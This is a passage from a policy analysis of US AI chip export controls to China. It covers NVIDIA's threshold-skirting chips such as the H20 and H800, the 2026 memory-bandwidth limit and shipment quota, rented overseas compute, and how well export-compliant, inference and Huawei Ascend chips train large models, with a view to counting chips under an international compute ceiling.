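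A limit on whole installations is hard for exporters to apply. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that a Chinese computer center could be below the supercomputer limit when it bought its chips and later expand with hardware from another supplier, and the original seller would have no way to know. IFP also found that the United States had no effective oversight of where AI chips went after export, so IFP wanted chips that could report which country they were in.

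The license requirement stopped NVIDIA's H20 sales almost immediately. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in April, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The government relented in July and later arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

By August, China had begun to discourage purchases. Its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on July 31 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in September it banned purchases by technology companies. NVIDIA reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July. Its H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million. At roughly $12,300 per chip, the price implied by the $16 billion order, sales had fallen from about 370,000 chips in an earlier quarter to about 4,000.

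NVIDIA had meanwhile prepared another card for China, the RTX 6000D. According to press reports, its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit the US government had introduced in April. Chinese demand was weak, and the regulator's September order covered this card too.

In December, Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule requires a license. By the end of 2025, the government was willing to approve chips far above the line that NVIDIA had designed the H20 to avoid. (New rules for such sales followed in 2026.)

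### Whether the lines held

This record gives little reason to trust a performance threshold. Each time the government set one, NVIDIA had a product just below it within months. The A800 was in production by the time the 2022 rule took effect. The press published the H20's specifications within about a month of the 2023 rule, and mass production was due in the second quarter of 2024. The government took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and another 18 months to restrict the H20.

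Buyers use those delays to stockpile. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies stock up on chipmaking equipment and on parts for supercomputers. The H800's seven months on the market gave buyers a similar opportunity. According to IFP, plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei bought a year's supply.

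Aarne and Petrie draw a more favorable conclusion from the same history. They write that the October 2023 definition appears to have covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. They cite the US thresholds as evidence that governments can define AI chips well enough for a rule to work, but don't recommend those thresholds for an international agreement. They expect the parties to any agreement to monitor its thresholds and renegotiate them as technology changes.

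Smuggling suggests that the legal alternatives had become much worse. A Chinese company had little reason to smuggle an H100 for training while it could openly buy an H800 with the same arithmetic speed. After October 2023, the best new chip it could buy without a license was the H20, and it needed nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. At $12,300 each, they would cost about $82,000, while an H100 cost around $31,000 in the United States. A smuggler could charge twice the American price for an H100 and still undercut the legal option. The 2023 threshold therefore greatly reduced the arithmetic speed of compliant chips, which is what it measured.

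For inference, the comparison favours the H20, which provides about three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H100 at the same prices. A company that wanted to run models with long conversations did not need smuggled chips, because it could buy H20s legally until April 2025, the month Aarne and Petrie published their report. Their claim is persuasive if the relevant chips are those best suited to training, but much less so if they include the chips that companies use to serve models, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

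The RTX 4090D, the Chinese version of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, was 11% slower than the original but had the same amount of memory, so about eleven of them could match ten originals. The threshold therefore barely reduced the computing power a buyer could assemble, and the government didn't collect even the advance notices that would have shown where the cards were going.

Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies could get around the thresholds by renting advanced chips from cloud providers headquartered in other countries, including the United States, as CSET pointed out in 2023. A limit on a country's chip stock would have the same gap unless it also counted the chips its companies rented.

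Under a ceiling that counted every chip by its speed, NVIDIA would have gained almost nothing by keeping the H20's TPP just below 2,400. At 2,400, the chip would have counted as 0.152 of an H100 instead of 0.150.

Smuggling would also be a different problem for a ceiling on chip stocks than it is for export controls. Officials can try to reduce smuggling, and export controls still work to the extent that they raise the price of chips. Under a ceiling, smuggled chips are part of a country's stock that inspectors don't know about. A definition that pushes buyers from legal purchases to smuggling may be a success for the people who wrote it, but inspectors would then have a less accurate count than when the same buyers ordered H800s openly.

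## Whether memory limits and shipment quotas mend the line

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside one on processing speed, and restricted how many chips of each type companies may ship to China. The 2023 chip rule had neither the memory limit nor the shipment quota. The quota doesn't limit the total computing power China may hold, but it is the closest existing rule to a quantity limit that depends on the type of chip.

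### Limits on speed and memory

Officials used to refuse licenses by default for chips like NVIDIA's H200. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM here means memory chips separate from the processor, including the stacked memory of data-center chips and the graphics memory of gaming cards. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, about three-quarters of each limit. The rule also names AMD's MI325X as a chip that qualifies.

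Summaries of the rule disagree about whether a chip must be below both limits. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, joins them with "or". The rule uses "and", as does IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s would qualify only under "or". Its arithmetic would be about a third slower than the H200's, but it would read its memory two-thirds faster, so it would be very good at inference. Requiring chips to be below both limits also avoids the mistake of the 2022 rule, which NVIDIA could escape by lowering just one of two figures.

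IAPS describes the two limits as stand-ins for a chip's ability to train advanced models, although memory bandwidth is a better guide to inference. The government had already used bandwidth as a criterion for restricting the H20 in April 2025, in the license requirement that NVIDIA disclosed. The January rule defines memory bandwidth in the regulations.

A chip designer can use some kinds of memory that the definition doesn't count. It excludes memory built into the processor, which gives the Groq 3 LPU its very high bandwidth. It also excludes memory that a chip reaches over its interconnect, as long as the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no maximum for it.

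### A chip made for one market

The H800 would qualify on performance alone, because it has the same TPP as the H100 and its links don't affect eligibility. But NVIDIA made it for China. The rule caps a product's exports to China at half of what its makers have shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a chip with no US sales has a quota of zero.

Getting around the quota would be expensive. If it had applied to the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025, NVIDIA would have had to find American buyers for 2.6 million, which would have cost about $32 billion at the price in that order. Few American companies would have wanted them, because they could buy H100s instead and the H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

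The rule's summary adds that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the bureau published the rule. That would exclude every later design, but the amended regulations don't repeat the condition. They only require exporters to report US shipments and explain any change in a model's specifications. If the condition isn't binding, NVIDIA could launch a new chip in both countries and earn a quota for it through US sales.

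Before export, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test, in the United States, a sample from each shipment. It confirms that the chip's speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are no higher than the exporter stated. The tests make it harder to ship a faster variant under the name of a chip that Americans buy. A ceiling on chip stocks would need similar tests, because otherwise its counting weights would depend on the manufacturers' own specifications.

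These terms don't apply to chips slow enough to need no license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If each card had the TPP of an RTX 5090D, the order would equal about 900,000 H100s in total TPP. The quota removes the incentive to design a chip for China just below a TPP of 21,000, but companies can still design one just below the licensing thresholds.

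### A quota for each product

Each product has its own quota, so the bureau never has to decide how many H200s equal one MI325X. The regulations measure the quota in TPP, but within a single product this is equivalent to counting chips. It also doesn't matter that TPP leaves out the H200's extra memory, because the H200 quota covers only H200s.

A ceiling on total capacity would let Chinese companies that didn't want MI325Xs buy more H200s, and every chip Huawei made would leave less room for imports. Under the quota, companies can't transfer an unused MI325X allowance to another chip, and China's own production and existing stock don't affect how much it can import. The total allowed under the quota also has no fixed limit, because it rises as Americans buy more of an eligible chip and whenever another product qualifies.

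The quota is based on all shipments to US customers since the chip's launch, so an H200 that an American company bought in 2024 and later scrapped would still add half a chip to China's quota. For older products the quota is nearly constant, because American buyers have moved on to newer ones.

Applying the H200 quota's percentage to newer chips would let China buy much more computing power. McGuire estimates that half of US purchases of NVIDIA's GB300, a more advanced chip, would come to 2.5 million chips. Selling that many to China in 2027 would increase the AI computing power it installs that year by over 1,000%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. A ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would stay the same if the government approved a faster chip.

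A ceiling alone, however, would not stop NVIDIA from filling China's entire allowance with chips designed for China, such as ones with unusually high bandwidth for their TPP. A government that wanted to prevent this and also limit the total would need both a quota and a ceiling.

### How many chips the quota allows

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates the quota at 850,000 chips, half the number of H200s it estimates were sold to US customers. According to the research group Epoch AI, NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation by the end of 2025. CNAS infers from the date the H200 became available that 2 million of these were H200s. It assumes that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to US customers, because about that share of the world's AI computing power outside China was in the United States in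 early 2025.

AMD's MI325X adds little. CNAS estimates that its worldwide sales equal 97,000 H200s in computing power, so China's quota would equal about 41,000. Together, the two products would give China the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. CNAS estimates that this is about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data center at the time, and about twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

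CNAS counts only these two chips because they were the only ones that met the rule's limits and fell under a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed the next day. It reasons that the government would approve sales that brought in tariff revenue. If officials approved every newly eligible chip, including the H100, the total would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents. The quota's size therefore depends more on which chips officials approve than on the uncertain number of H200 sales.

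McGuire estimates about 1 million H200s because he counts all 2 million as US sales, and he adds a possible 1 million H100s. The estimates are close, but both depend on guesses about how many H200s NVIDIA sold and where they went. The regulations require exporters to give the bureau the actual figures.

### Reasons for the rule and the criticism

The administration presented the sales as good for American industry. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump citing jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers. According to the rule, the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities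 or supply, and to protect US customers' access to chip factories. As in the H20 debate, nobody argued that inference was safer than training.

McGuire considers the policy incoherent. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Since high-bandwidth memory is scarce, he doubts anyone could honestly certify this, so a strict reading would block most or all exports. Under a loose reading, he thinks the conditions would protect nothing, because the Commerce Department could hardly prove that a certification was knowingly false. He would rather deny China all AI chips.

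CNAS has similar doubts about the supply condition. It cites the head of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, as saying that capacity for advanced chips was about three times short of demand. It also points out that the government can change the quota or approve exports above it at any time. But CNAS says a fixed quantity could help the United States, because the American lead would grow if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed constant.

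The rule also requires buyers to keep military users from using the chips, including over the internet. CNAS doesn't expect Chinese cloud companies to report customers against their government's wishes, and it warns that buyers could pass chips on to others once the chips were in China. It suggests that the bureau require technology that verifies a chip's location, although that wouldn't reveal who was using the chip.

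These objections are weaker against a ceiling on total stocks. A regulator enforcing a national ceiling needs to know how many chips are in the country, and that total doesn't change if Alibaba resells some of its H200s to another Chinese company. Enforcing the quota takes even less information, since customs records and the manufacturers' sales are enough. The conditions about users are harder to enforce, and a discount for inference would depend on similar conditions.

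### What NVIDIA sold

NVIDIA had sold no H200s to China by February 24, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had started but were "very few", as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

US officials had approved far more. On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licenses for 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The licenses allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Officials granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them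 "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

*Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, a blog post by Mark (2026), divides the total into 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips. The H200s would fit comfortably within CNAS's estimate of the quota, but the AMD chips would exceed it several times over if they were all MI325Xs. They may have included a slower AMD chip, or AMD may have sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than CNAS thought. Officials also may not have applied the quota to AMD.

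The Chinese government turned out to be the tighter constraint. In July, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne cites, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. China was thus treating training and inference differently based on how the buyer planned to use the chip, with the aim of depending less on American technology.

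By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while China withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, so buyers evidently wanted many more of the chips than they could get.

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress gave the figure on November 17 and said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. At $31,000 each, roughly the American price of an H100, $2.4 billion would pay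 for about 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of CNAS's estimated quota. That number is also hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, unless NVIDIA had yet to record most of those as sales.

There were so few deliveries that the quota probably never limited what China could buy. Its first year therefore provides little evidence about whether, once it did, exporters would obey it or try to raise it by inflating their US sales.

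### Chips rented abroad

The January rule kept the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026) explains that the rule didn't stop those companies from renting other firms' chips there. The US government issued new rules against such rentals on November 16, the day before Kress announced the halt, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The restriction on remote access took effect on November 19.

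Distance does little to hinder a company that rents chips abroad. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text, stored at four bytes each, take up 60 TB. A 25 Gbit/s link can carry that from Shanghai to a data center in Malaysia in a little over five hours. After training, a 70-billion-parameter model can be sent back over the same link in 45 seconds. Inference requires even less data transfer, because only prompts and answers have to be sent.

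A ceiling that counts only chips on a country's own soil could miss a large number of chips that its companies rent abroad. Suppose a country has reached a ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents, and its companies rent another 300,000 in neighboring countries. Inspectors at home would find no violation, but the companies could use 60% more computing speed than the ceiling allows. Counting every inference chip and gaming card at home would not fix this, because the count would still exclude the rented chips.

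The obvious remedy is to count a chip toward the allowance of the user's country. That is harder than counting hardware, because a provider can rent the same chip to a Chinese company and a Brazilian one on the same day, and a customer can sign the contract through a front company. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a rented chip counts for the country where it is located. Counting it there too would use up two allowances for one chip, but otherwise a country could fill its territory with chips for foreign customers and take them over later.

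NVIDIA seems to have responded to the uncertainty by holding back hardware. In late November it told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Cloud providers in those countries can rent computing power to Chinese customers. If the new rules caused the halt, they also stopped deliveries to providers with no Chinese customers.

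Rented chips should arguably count at less than their full weight. A ceiling is partly meant to stop a country from suddenly using its chips for a forbidden training run, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer as soon as it notices one. Nobody can remotely cut off chips in the customer's own building. The discount would make sense only if the provider could tell what its customers were computing and its own government wanted the run stopped.

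## Whether export-compliant and inference chips can train large models

Counting a chip at a discount makes sense only if it trains models less well than its rated speed suggests. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies, because export controls have left them training on weaker chips than their American competitors use.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to many small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses 37 billion parameters per token.

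Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Pretraining, the first phase on general text, accounted for over 95% of that and lasted less than two months. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and test runs.

DeepSeek's engineers put the training compute at about 250 billion operations per token in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. That is nearly four times the threshold at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban a training run. Each chip did about 386 trillion useful operations per second, which gives a utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic) of 39% at 16 bits. Zhao and colleagues measured 39% or 44%, depending on how they counted one part of the calculation.

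The H800's slow links were an obstacle. When a token's experts are on different chips, its data has to travel to them and back. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers stopped splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips, which requires fast NVLink connections. They also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip send data for one batch while it calculates on another.

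In a third change, DeepSeek's engineers designed the model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. They did this because the links between servers carry roughly a quarter as much data as NVLink does within a server. If a token needs three experts on the same server, its data crosses the slower link once, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips. The outgoing data also travels as 8-bit numbers, which halves its size.

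These methods took some computing power, tying up as many as 20 of each chip's processing blocks (an H100 has 132) to move data. Even so, DeepSeek got about as much useful work from each H800 as the training of the Romanian Neurograf models got from each H100 (405 trillion operations per second). The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, which did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, a format that can run twice as fast. DeepSeek might have finished sooner with full-speed links, but the result gives no reason to count an H800 as much less than an H100.

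### Training on H20s

No developer appears to have published a full account of training a large model on H20s. Tencent may have trained Hunyuan-Large on them, according to IFP, which cites Tencent's own reports and describes the model as similar in size to DeepSeek-V3. Tencent hasn't disclosed how long the training took, but IFP calculates that it would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the US supercomputer limit.

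Speed tests provide firmer evidence. *Static Batching of Irregular Workloads on GPUs* (2025) presents a program for the matrix multiplications in mixture-of-experts models. The program is meant for inference, but the same kind of multiplication takes up most of a training step. When the experts had equal amounts of work, the program reached up to 95% of peak 16-bit speed on an H20 and 85% on an H800. In the least favorable case, it reached about 90% on the H20 and 60% on the H800. The H20 therefore ran at 0.165 to 0.22 times the speed of the H800, compared with 0.15 by rated speed.

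The H20 gets closer to its peak arithmetic speed because that peak is low relative to its memory bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that an H20 must do about 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about 590 for an H100. Ordinary training with large batches exceeds both thresholds, so the H20 is slower by the full difference in arithmetic speed. When batches are small or uneven, the H100 becomes limited by memory long before the H20 does.

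### Ant Group's mix of chips

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained its Ling-Plus model on five types of hardware because it couldn't get enough of the best chips. According to its report, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the model has 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 9 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

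Ant doesn't name the chips, but device D has the same speed and memory as an H100 or H800, and device E is consistent with the H20. The last column shows the hourly cost of renting peak speed equal to one H100's, at Ant's listed prices.

| Device | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Cost per hour (yuan) | Cost per H100 of peak speed (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7.00 | 18.7 |
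| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.50 | 37.1 |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10.00 | 31.7 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.50 | 27.5 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 37.9 |

Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan with device D and 5.08 million with a lower-specification system, a saving of 20%. It doesn't say which chips the cheaper system used. Device A is the obvious candidate, because it costs about a third less than device D per unit of peak speed. Device E costs 38% more than D by the same measure, so it could have produced the saving only by reaching a share of its peak speed about 1.7 times as large as D's. That is possible, because Ant's figures imply that D reached only about 21% of its peak.

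The cheaper hardware made the work harder. When Ant moved training from one type of chip to another, small differences in rounding built up and could change the outcome substantially. At times the model's error also jumped or grew out of control, or too many tokens went to the same experts. Ant attributes these problems partly to changes in the model's design. The finished model performed about as well as others of its size.

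### Training on Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of the arithmetic speed of an H100, based on IFP's comparison with the H200. In December 2025, IFP thought the real gap was wider because Huawei's software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. It wrote that Chinese models were still overwhelmingly trained on American chips. Six months later, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

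Software and reliability are more likely explanations for this than the chip's design. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by a laboratory at the state-owned company China Telecom, describes the 910C as strong at matrix arithmetic and more limited in memory bandwidth. That is nearly the opposite of the H20, and on paper it suits training better than inference. Engineers can improve software and reliability on chips that a country already owns.

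Several teams have trained language models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports training on about 6,000 of them at 30% utilization and rates the resulting model as comparable to DeepSeek's R1. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller run that processed 2.8 trillion tokens in 28 days on 128 of the older Ascend 910B chips, or about 86,000 chip-hours.

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training is the later phase of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The announcement, republished by the Chinese finance site 金融界 as *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), reports utilization of over 30%.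 The run shows that the chips can update every parameter of a very large model, but post-training can be a tiny part of the total training work, as it was for DeepSeek-V3, where it took 0.2% of the chip-hours.

China Telecom's Xing 4 is stronger evidence because the company pretrained it on a large cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent in arithmetic speed to about 6,200 H100s. The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token. In November 2026 the company released the weights of a version, Xing4.1-Preview, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The company is now training models with about a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

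Like DeepSeek, China Telecom changed its model to fit the chip. It chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which gave the chips larger matrices to multiply and made training about 10% faster. It also found that the ordinary processors that hand out work to the Ascends were sometimes late, which left other chips waiting. Delays like these don't appear on a chip's datasheet, but they slow training more as the number of chips grows. Reserving processor cores for handing out work raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

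*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented test. Its developers, mostly at Tsinghua University, trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. Each chip has 64 GB of memory and just under half the H100's 16-bit speed. The cluster reached 35% utilization and about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate it would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and reach 10²⁵ in 58. The developers were testing training software, and the paper doesn't present a finished model.

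Zhai and colleagues also report that in about 3% of training steps, too many tokens went to experts on the same chips, which could then run out of memory and stop the whole job. With earlier software on 512 chips, each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Operators could prevent the crashes by keeping memory in reserve, but utilization then fell from 30% to under 25%. The new software adjusts memory use during the run.

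More attempts to train models on Chinese chips are likely. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A shortage of computing power still holds developers back. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, scored its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

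### Chips sold for inference

Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, could only do inference. It multiplied 8-bit integers, which are precise enough to run many trained models but too coarse for the tiny adjustments made during training. Google added floating-point arithmetic in the next generation so the chips could also train models. Google recommends even its forthcoming inference chip, the TPU 8i, for reinforcement learning.

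Low precision is no longer a reliable sign that a chip can't train large models. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit floating-point numbers for training. Before that, developers had mainly used such short numbers to save memory when running finished models.

DeepSeek made 8-bit numbers work for training through software. It gives each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one unusually large value doesn't force the rest to round to zero. The H800's matrix circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with 4,096 products per sum. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also keeps a more precise master copy of the parameters. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25%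 of the result with 16-bit numbers.

A regulator who classified a chip's 8-bit speed as inference capacity in 2023 would have been wrong by the end of 2024, though the chips hadn't changed. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s and runs the finished model on the same type of chip.

### A large run on H20s and H100s

Suppose two companies each want to do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. One has 20,000 H20s and the other has 20,000 H100s. Both train with 8-bit numbers and reach 50% of peak speed, the same assumption that Scher and colleagues use in the draft treaty. The time is the size of the run divided by the cluster's useful speed:

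H20: 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 296 × 10¹² × 0.5) = 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

H100: 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) = 0.51 million seconds, or about 6 days

The company with H20s has to wait an extra month. That delay is a serious handicap for a commercial laboratory, but it would hardly stop a government that had decided to break a treaty. Twenty thousand H20s are also only about 1.5% of the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025.

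| | 20,000 H20s | 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 39 days | 6 days |
| Chip-hours | 18.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Electricity used by the chips | 7,500 MWh | 2,000 MWh |
| Purchase price of the chips | $246 million | $500–600 million |
| Cost of the run at Ant's hourly rates | 106 million yuan | 77 million yuan |

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the H100's power use as 700 watts and its price as $25,000–30,000. The H20 uses up to 400 watts, and the Chinese order implies a price of $12,300. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $550,000, which is small compared with the other costs.

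The price penalty depends on whether the company buys or rents. Buying enough H20s to match one H100's arithmetic speed would cost about three times as much as the H100. At Ant's hourly rates, the same training costs only 37% more on H20s, probably because chips like the H100 are scarce and expensive in China. IFP estimates a similar penalty, about 50%, for building a training cluster from H200s instead of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

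Matching the H100s' speed would take more networking too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like DeepSeek's costs about $4,400 per chip. A cluster with the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need 13,700 H20s, which would raise the network's cost from $9 million to $60 million. The company might save some of this by having several H20s share a connection, because each produces less data per second.

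Failures also become more common as the number of chips and the length of the run increase. If an H20 is as reliable as an H100, the 39-day run would have nearly seven times as many interruptions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the slow start after each restart cut average utilization from 21% to 18%, even on NVIDIA's much newer B300s.

Finally, 50% of peak 8-bit speed is optimistic. DeepSeek achieved 386 trillion operations per second, about 20% of the H800's 8-bit peak. At that utilization, the run would take 15 days on the H100s and 100 days on the H20s. The speed tests on the two chips suggest that H20s would get closer to their peak than H100s, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

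### Inference inside a training run

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and then learns from the graded ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generation a "critical bottleneck" for this kind of training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so generation makes up at least a quarter of the arithmetic. The proportion rises if the developer discards some answers.

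Generation takes up a larger share of the time because it leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In the earlier example of a server with eight H100s, a 70-billion-parameter model and long conversations, the server generates about 4,800 tokens per second. If it reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak while learning, it can learn from about 7,500 tokens per second, so it would spend 61% of its time generating. The share is higher when answers vary in length and chips sit idle until the longest answers are finished.

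Generation and learning can run on different chips. China Telecom uses a separate pool of chips for each and periodically copies the updated parameters from the learning pool to the generation pool. A developer with both H100s and H20s could therefore use the H20s only for generation, where their slow arithmetic matters least.

Using H20s to generate text while H100s train on it could greatly increase how much reinforcement learning a stock of chips can do. Suppose a developer has 100 H100 servers that do both the generation and the training, processing about 293,000 tokens per second in total. The developer then adds 130 servers with eight H20s each, which take over all the generation at about 5,800 tokens per second per server. The H100s can then train full-time, and the total rises to about 754,000 tokens per second. Measured by TPP, the developer's stock has grown by less than 20%, but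 it does 2.6 times as much reinforcement learning.

The gain depends on long conversations and a model that needs a lot of memory for each one. With the much smaller caches that DeepSeek's technique allows, an H20 generates only about 35% as many tokens as an H100. The overall effect also depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. DeepSeek-V3 needed very little, but developers have used far more since reasoning models appeared.

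### Which chips could have a discount

The case for a discount is weakest for the H20, although it is the chip people most often associate with inference. Counting by TPP already gives it a low weight, and every measurement and estimate here puts its real value above that weight.

| Basis for the weight | One H20 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rated speed (TPP) | 0.15 |
| Matrix multiplication, even workload | 0.165 |
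| Matrix multiplication, least favorable workload | 0.22 |
| Generating samples, small caches | 0.35 |
| Generating samples, large caches | 1.2 |

Halving the H20's weight to 0.075 would allow a country to hold twice as many H20s, which TPP already undercounts. There is no clear case for lowering the TPU 8i's weight either, because its ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is close to the H100's.

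A regulator that weighted chips by utilization could give Ascend chips a small discount. The Chinese clusters reached 30–35% utilization, compared with 39–44% for DeepSeek's H800s, which would justify reducing the Ascend chips' weight by roughly 10–30%. But Ant's figures imply about 21% for chips with the H100's specifications, and the B300s in the Beam run did no better. Utilization seems to depend at least as much on the developers and their model as on the chip. Any discount for poor software would also have to shrink as the software improved, and China Telecom and Tsinghua's developers have published many of their methods.

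A large discount makes sense only for a chip with an obstacle to training that software can't easily remove. Google's first TPU could have counted for zero. Among current products, the Groq 3 LPU comes closest because it has only about 500 MB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the data that must be held in memory to train DeepSeek-V3 would fill 134 H100s or more than 21,000 LPUs. A regulator could reasonably give the LPU a very low weight, provided its owners couldn't make up for its small memory by keeping most of that data in other memory.

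## Whether consumer cards can be pooled for large training runs

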